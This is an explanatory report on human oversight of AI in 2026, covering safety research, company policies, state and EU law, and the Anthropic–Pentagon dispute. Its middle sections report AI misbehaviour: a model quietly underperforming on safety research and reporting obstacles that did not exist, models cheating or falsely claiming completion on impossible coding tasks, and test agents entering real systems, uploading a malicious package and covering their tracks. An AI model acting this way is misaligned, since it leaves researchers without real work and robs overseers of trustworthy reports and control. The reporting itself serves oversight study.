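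Combining many results into one assessment is also a problem if the results share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is 10 per cent. Copies of one agent share training and data, so their studies are more likely to share a flaw that nobody has identified.

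The paper is an argument with no experiments of its own, but it cites tests in which companies gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew no solution existed. Safety researchers rarely know the answer in advance, although the paper acknowledges that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch.

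Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good performance carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Neither remedy is ready, because nobody can yet predict when good performance will carry over, and existing methods can't properly recombine judgements that share a hidden flaw. They also suggest testing agents on research problems that people have solved since the agents' training ended, or hiding errors in a set of papers to see whether reviewers find them. The hidden errors resemble those planted in insurance claims, which can expose careless review.

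Outside readers can still find weaknesses in an argument written for people. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

### A model that quietly did worse work

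In November 2026 OpenAI reported a failure of this kind. Researchers who used its GPT-6 Astra model for safety work had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One of them had spent days on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models, and the project moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

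OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Most of the gap remained after the researchers set aside open refusals and sessions in which the model's written reasoning showed that it had decided to hold back. Reading that reasoning therefore catches some cases of holding back, but it can't establish that a model did its best.

The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes AI researcher Neel Nanda's reply that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Whatever the model's motive, a researcher whose experiment fails may conclude that a useful safety method doesn't work.

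The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One automated grader scored quiet underperformance higher than an open refusal or a complete answer, though OpenAI could not show that this caused the behaviour. This resembles what Bowkis and colleagues predicted, except that the flawed approval may have come from a program.

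People discovered the problem by comparing one model with another, which suggests that a company could check for it by giving a model the same tasks under different descriptions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 16 to 10 per cent, the company would need roughly 490 graded items under each description, or more if the items in one task tend to succeed or fail together. It could easily grade that many. A researcher working on a single project can't see the difference, because she sees each task under only one description.

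### When tests reached real systems

Safety testing can also cause harm directly. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

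Anthropic blamed both the faulty setup and the models' behaviour. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Isolation is a strong safeguard only if someone has set it up correctly, as the deleted databases at PocketOS also showed. In Anthropic's cases, the harm fell on outside organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

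### Whether people can stay in charge

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AI improves, it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to it on more and more decisions. Under full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic choices. Redwood warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and says that gaining more time for safety work would be much better.

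When research moves faster, more progress is lost while waiting for a human decision. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a one-week wait now loses as much progress as a two-week wait did. Three internal models between July and October is roughly one every six weeks. If all other work stopped for a one-week review of each model, the cycle would take about 17 per cent longer, a much larger delay than in Timothy B. Lee's factory example.

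But other work need not all stop, and people can stay in charge without making every decision. They can keep the decisions that determine how much damage an agent could do, such as whether to train a larger model, what systems agents may access, whether a new model is fit for internal use and when to release it. A company makes perhaps a few dozen of these decisions a year, while agents make over a billion decisions in a month. Redwood's post allows for such a division, in which people could rely on AI for some kinds of work and keep others, including strategy, until AI systems had earned more trust.

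Anthropic still works roughly this way. METR found that people remained in control of its research and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Claude is also getting better at judging what to try next. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

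Redwood's claim is therefore stronger for everyday research choices than for decisions about releases and access. Yet human control over those decisions can also become nominal. An executive who approves a release after reading an agent-written summary of tests that agents ran may have little more basis for the decision than Cigna's doctors had in 1.2 seconds. She needs some evidence that people gathered or checked themselves, and an employer that will accept a refusal. The plans in Anthropic's filing make a refusal harder to accept. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) interprets the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have its models help build better ones, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

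### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written policies on when they would slow down, and competition has weakened some of them. Anthropic had promised to hold back models if its safeguards were inadequate for their risks, but it narrowed that commitment in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic promises in the revised policy to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

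Anthropic's promise to delay now lapses when the race is close, which is when a delay would hurt the company most and when, judging by race models, it is likely to be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the public may face the same danger from a system with weaker safeguards. But any company can make this argument, because each can regard itself as the careful one.

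OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can observe a rival's release more easily than they can observe Anthropic's opinion of its own lead. The clause offers less guidance on internal use, because a rival may use a dangerous model in its own research for months without releasing it.

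Companies also interpret their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes one for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. OpenAI decided in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first time a model it released had done so. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI increased its monitoring and released the model anyway.

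Despite competition, OpenAI paused some model development after the Hugging Face break-in while it worked on its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability as reasons for urgency. But OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 16 days after publishing that statement, at a time when it was trying to win business customers back from Anthropic.

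Several leaders would prefer a restriction that also binds their rivals. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the United States could not pause because China would not. A US agreement would not answer that objection, but it could stop American companies from using one another as an excuse for not slowing down.

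On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

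Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then make its agents much better at long tasks without improving their text prediction. Astra's gap between safety work and other work appeared during reinforcement learning, so relying on it more could be harmful.

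Kaplan objects more to how shared limits would be measured than to the limits themselves. A combination of tests might be harder to game, but it would also be harder to agree on. Any such limit would have to cover models in internal use. Otherwise, a company with a powerful unreleased model could keep to the agreement while its agents built the next one. Someone outside the company would also have to check compliance.

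### Which outside checks reach internal use

METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough by an outside group so far. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated how fast research was accelerating. This is good evidence that outsiders need to see internal data.

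Readers can't check METR's own conclusions as easily, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible. A regulator could check the conclusions by reading the full version in confidence, but Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and set the terms. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

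Voluntary access also depends on staff feeling free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Two of them said the company gave their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason, and one of the two had been responsible for coordinating with METR. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that remaining employees can't easily tell which account is true, and that this may discourage them from speaking up.

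Government measures add some obligations. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) describes the timetable for the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers Illinois's audit law.

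| Measure | Timing | What it asks of large developers | Weakness for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Developers assess their own risks |
| White House Accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer must notice the incident |
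| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits | Audits begin only in 2028 |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state therefore sees the companies' conclusions but not the underlying evidence. The law treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so quiet underperformance like Astra's might not qualify.

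The Accord's auditors could look further, depending on what the companies let them examine. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules but has no common standard for judging those rules. Useful standards would require access to unreleased models, tests of whether monitors catch planted failures, and a record of who approved each internal deployment.

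Only the state laws carry penalties. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. A fine that small won't outweigh the gain from finishing a model a week earlier, although a public finding against a company could still drive customers away. Independent audits might do more, but OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for them in several states, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios. By the time Illinois's audits begin in 2028, Anthropic could have made more than two further years of progress at its earlier pace.

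## Developers' terms of use and the dispute with the US military

Governments are only beginning to audit AI developers, but developers already set rules for their customers. Anyone who uses a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or builds one into a product, accepts a usage policy. The argument from competitive pressure works only if no law, court, insurer or customer holds all rivals to the same level of checking. A developer might do this through its terms, which can bind thousands of deployers in many countries without a new law.

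### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy requires a form of prior approval in 11 areas. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it.

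OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". For its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* calls only for "human involvement", which a quick signature might satisfy. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision", but a deployer could argue that checking a sample of decisions counts as supervision.

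| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Areas named** | Legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, healthcare access, public benefits, legal status | 12 examples: most of the same areas, plus critical infrastructure, product safety components, and national security and law enforcement | Seven examples: employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance, social welfare |
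| **When a person must check** | Before the advice or decision takes effect | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Reviewer's qualifications** | Training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence | None stated |
| **Telling the person affected** | Must say clearly that AI was used | None stated beyond bans on deception | None stated beyond bans on deception |

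If Nolla's acne app ran on Claude, Anthropic's terms would require a qualified person to review every prescription. The last stage of Utah's pilot, in which doctors read only a sample, would break those terms. Google's terms would probably allow it.

Anthropic does not require review of decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. Medicare's WISeR pilot follows a similar rule, and the exemption makes sense because an insurer has little reason to approve claims carelessly. But Anthropic also exempts uses in which the model applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. Cigna's PxDx was essentially a fixed list, so an insurer could argue that the terms allow Claude to apply such a list and deny claims without review.

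For machines that could injure people, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. Waymo's remote staff advise cars but do not watch them continuously, so they might not meet the requirement for a person who can observe and stop the equipment.

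A developer can change its terms much faster than a legislature can change a law. In 2025 Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic could loosen it again, and the patients and tenants it protects would have no say in the change.

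### Enforcing terms on customers

Developers use software to look for violations. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes both automated detection and human review. Anthropic can warn customers, or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, but customers can appeal. For a business that has built its product on one model, losing access could cost far more than a regulator's fine.

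A developer could also sue a customer for breach of contract, but it would usually have to show its own loss. When a clinic skips a review, most of the harm falls on the patient, who is not a party to the clinic's contract with its software supplier. The patients suing UnitedHealth had a better basis for a contract claim because the insurer's own documents described who would make coverage decisions.

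Monitoring works best when the request itself shows the violation. A request for help designing a bomb makes the purpose clear, but when a clinic sends in 1,000 patient records and gets back 1,000 recommendations, the developer can't tell whether a doctor will spend five minutes on each or sign them all at once. Developers could ask for records of how long reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the AI, or require customers to test reviewers with planted errors. None of the three policies includes either measure, and a developer that earns money from each request has little reason to suspend a large customer on suspicion alone.

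A deployer can also avoid a developer's supervision by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer can't see what users do or cut them off.

Even when a model is closed, its developer can't see how some customers use it. Anthropic supplies US national security agencies with a version called Claude Gov and cannot read what they ask it. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the limits on military use as "purely contractual", because Anthropic can't enforce them technically. The company and the US military nevertheless spent months fighting over these limits.

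### The demand and the refusal

Lin's order describes the early history, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

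That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance partly because the law was not written with AI's abilities in mind, and partly because Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended. The company also objected on moral grounds, because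 it regarded the limits as essential to the purpose for which it was founded. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would imply that Claude was a danger to the military and shut the company out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

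Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios.

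The department did not behave as if Claude were an urgent danger. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

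### Two designations and two rulings

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

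Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin set aside the first designation. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

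On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but reasoned that the company's training shapes how each new version behaves and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. It also found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its public views.

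Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

The second designation still stands. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit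 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes further than the two limits at issue in the negotiations. Anthropic's standard policy does prohibit both uses, so a weapons manufacturer on ordinary commercial terms could not use Claude to design its products. His complaint therefore describes the terms for the department's suppliers better than the department's own contract.

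### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with it. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operations, but even having to make that call could be a serious problem in combat.

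Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be beyond a model's abilities. The company trained Claude and knows a good deal about how it fails. A manufacturer that thinks its parachute will not open reliably above a certain speed should say so, whatever the law allows. But the department has evidence that Anthropic lacks, because it runs its own tests and can see how its staff use the model. A joint trial with an agreed maximum error rate might have settled the dispute over reliability, but it would not have resolved Anthropic's objection to surveillance, which might grow stronger as the model improved.

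Both arguments allow the department and Anthropic to end their relationship. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it leave. The democratic argument is much weaker as a reason to penalise Anthropic for declining. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought a complete break was reasonable because examining every use of Claude by every main contractor would cause delay, expense and uncertainty. That is a practical reason for removing Claude from military systems, but not for Hegseth's original order, which barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated work.

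### What the military's own rule requires

A clause allowing all lawful uses does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last substantially revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

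The 2023 version also requires realistic testing and trained operators. A weapon that cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including certain supervised weapons that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

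The directive therefore permits some weapons that Anthropic's terms rule out. It is departmental policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is also accepting those later changes.

OpenAI's position is closer to the directive than to Anthropic's terms. In its undated principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but does not require a human decision on every action. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. If a commander approved one type of target in one area for six hours, and the system attacked 200 targets and misidentified 1 per cent of them, it would hit two wrong targets that nobody had a chance to review. The commander's limits would contain the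 damage but, like the cap on Terminal 3's payroll agent, would not reveal the mistakes.

In its principles, OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output, and calls for judgement that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". These principles are not contract terms, however, and critics cited by Axios think OpenAI's agreement with the department leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business his company lost.

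An army that keeps people involved may also worry that its enemy will not. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

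Without a written text, neither country can show that the other has broken its commitment. Even a written version of Bessent's sentence would leave much undecided, because a commander who sets only a target type and an area is still involved in the decision. A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions need a person, at what point, and how the other side could check. Checking would be hard, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other.

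### What one refusal achieves

Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the US military, since OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's move to exclude Anthropic. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If two rivals could provide the same service and each had an even chance of refusing, one company's refusal would deny the military that service only a quarter of the time. With four such rivals, the figure would be about 6 per cent.

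By Michael's account, the refusal kept Claude out of the uses that Anthropic thought it could not handle. The switch to a rival's model reduces the risk if that model is more reliable than Claude in those uses, but if the two are about equally unreliable, people near the target are no safer.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse, which a smaller supplier could not. The full $200 million over two years would average $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to its other business was much larger. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because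 it saw a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Anthropic also gained some customers when its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal.

The dispute could make other developers more or less likely to ask for limits of their own. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a company that wants to keep such people may ask for limits. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made asking riskier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could now treat a logistics firm as a supply chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. A developer with less money than Anthropic might accept the department's terms without raising its doubts about a model, and the department would miss a warning it could have used.

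A developer's refusal is more likely to change what the military does when rivals can't match its model, or when they insist on the same limit. Even then, the government might try to force a developer to supply its model, as Hegseth threatened, or run an open-weight model without any developer's consent. Congress could limit autonomous weapons by law, which would bind the department whichever model it used and narrow what "all lawful uses" allows.

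## European oversight law and US trading controls

A law can hold every firm in a market to the same level of checking, whereas a developer's terms bind only its own customers and California's order on freeways binds only Waymo. The European Union's AI Act requires a capable person to oversee certain AI systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to run automatic checks on every order, but doesn't require a person to approve each one.

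### The capable overseer in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that forms part of a product needing an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. They also include AI for uses that the Act lists in eight areas, among them hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and public benefits.

Many of the agents described so far would fall outside these duties. A European version of Utah's prescription software would probably count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk, but a coding agent or an invoice agent normally would not be high-risk. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law and excludes military systems. It lists health insurance pricing as high-risk but not the handling of private claims, so a tool like Cigna's PxDx might not be covered either.

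Article 14 tells developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

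Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article specifies how many errors overseers must catch or how long they must spend on each case. An employee with the right training and authority who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding this.

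Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two. Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But the threat is serious only if a regulator can find the violation, and developers usually assess their own compliance.

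### How the Act fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits systems with a fixed purpose better than agents that can do many things. Classification depends on the developer's intended use for a system, and is difficult even for ordinary AI. In a study the article cites, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of the 106 uses they examined.

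Draft guidelines from the European Commission in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the developer's other materials suggested such uses. This could give developers a reason to forbid using the system for hiring or credit decisions altogether, because allowing those uses under human review might bring the whole system under the AI Act's strictest rules.

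Agents also make the overseer's task harder. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a stop button helps only if somebody can recognise when to press it, and that reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. They add that many tasks have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, so an overseer may have no clear standard for judging its decision wrong.

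These are good objections to relying on interruption, but Article 14 does not require a person to watch every action live. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes how a developer could comply by making the agent wait for approval before taking irreversible steps.

The article also argues that, although a developer must specify oversight measures, the Act does not clearly oblige a deployer to put complex ones in place. This reading is open to dispute, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and refers to their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures the developer indicates. A court could reasonably conclude that deployers must implement those measures. Until one does, a deployer that wants to save money can argue for the looser reading.

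### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months and delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months.

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

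The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defend the delay on the grounds that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Applying the duties anyway would have raised costs and led countries to interpret them differently. A company that had to guess what "effective" oversight meant might also have bought the wrong system or produced paperwork just to protect itself.

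The case against delay is that companies are already using these systems on people. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties. The late standards also don't justify the full delay, because a hospital or employer can give a reviewer training, authority and enough time without a technical standard.

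The delay will also have effects after 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems that reach the market before the new date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole model of product, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet them from the start.

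The exemption rewards companies for launching early and for keeping an old design unchanged, even when a change would make it safer. Agents may lose the exemption sooner than other software because developers replace the underlying models so often, but only if regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

Some parts of the Act still take effect on schedule. National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause, and older EU laws already restrict some automated decisions.

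### Data protection and product liability

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

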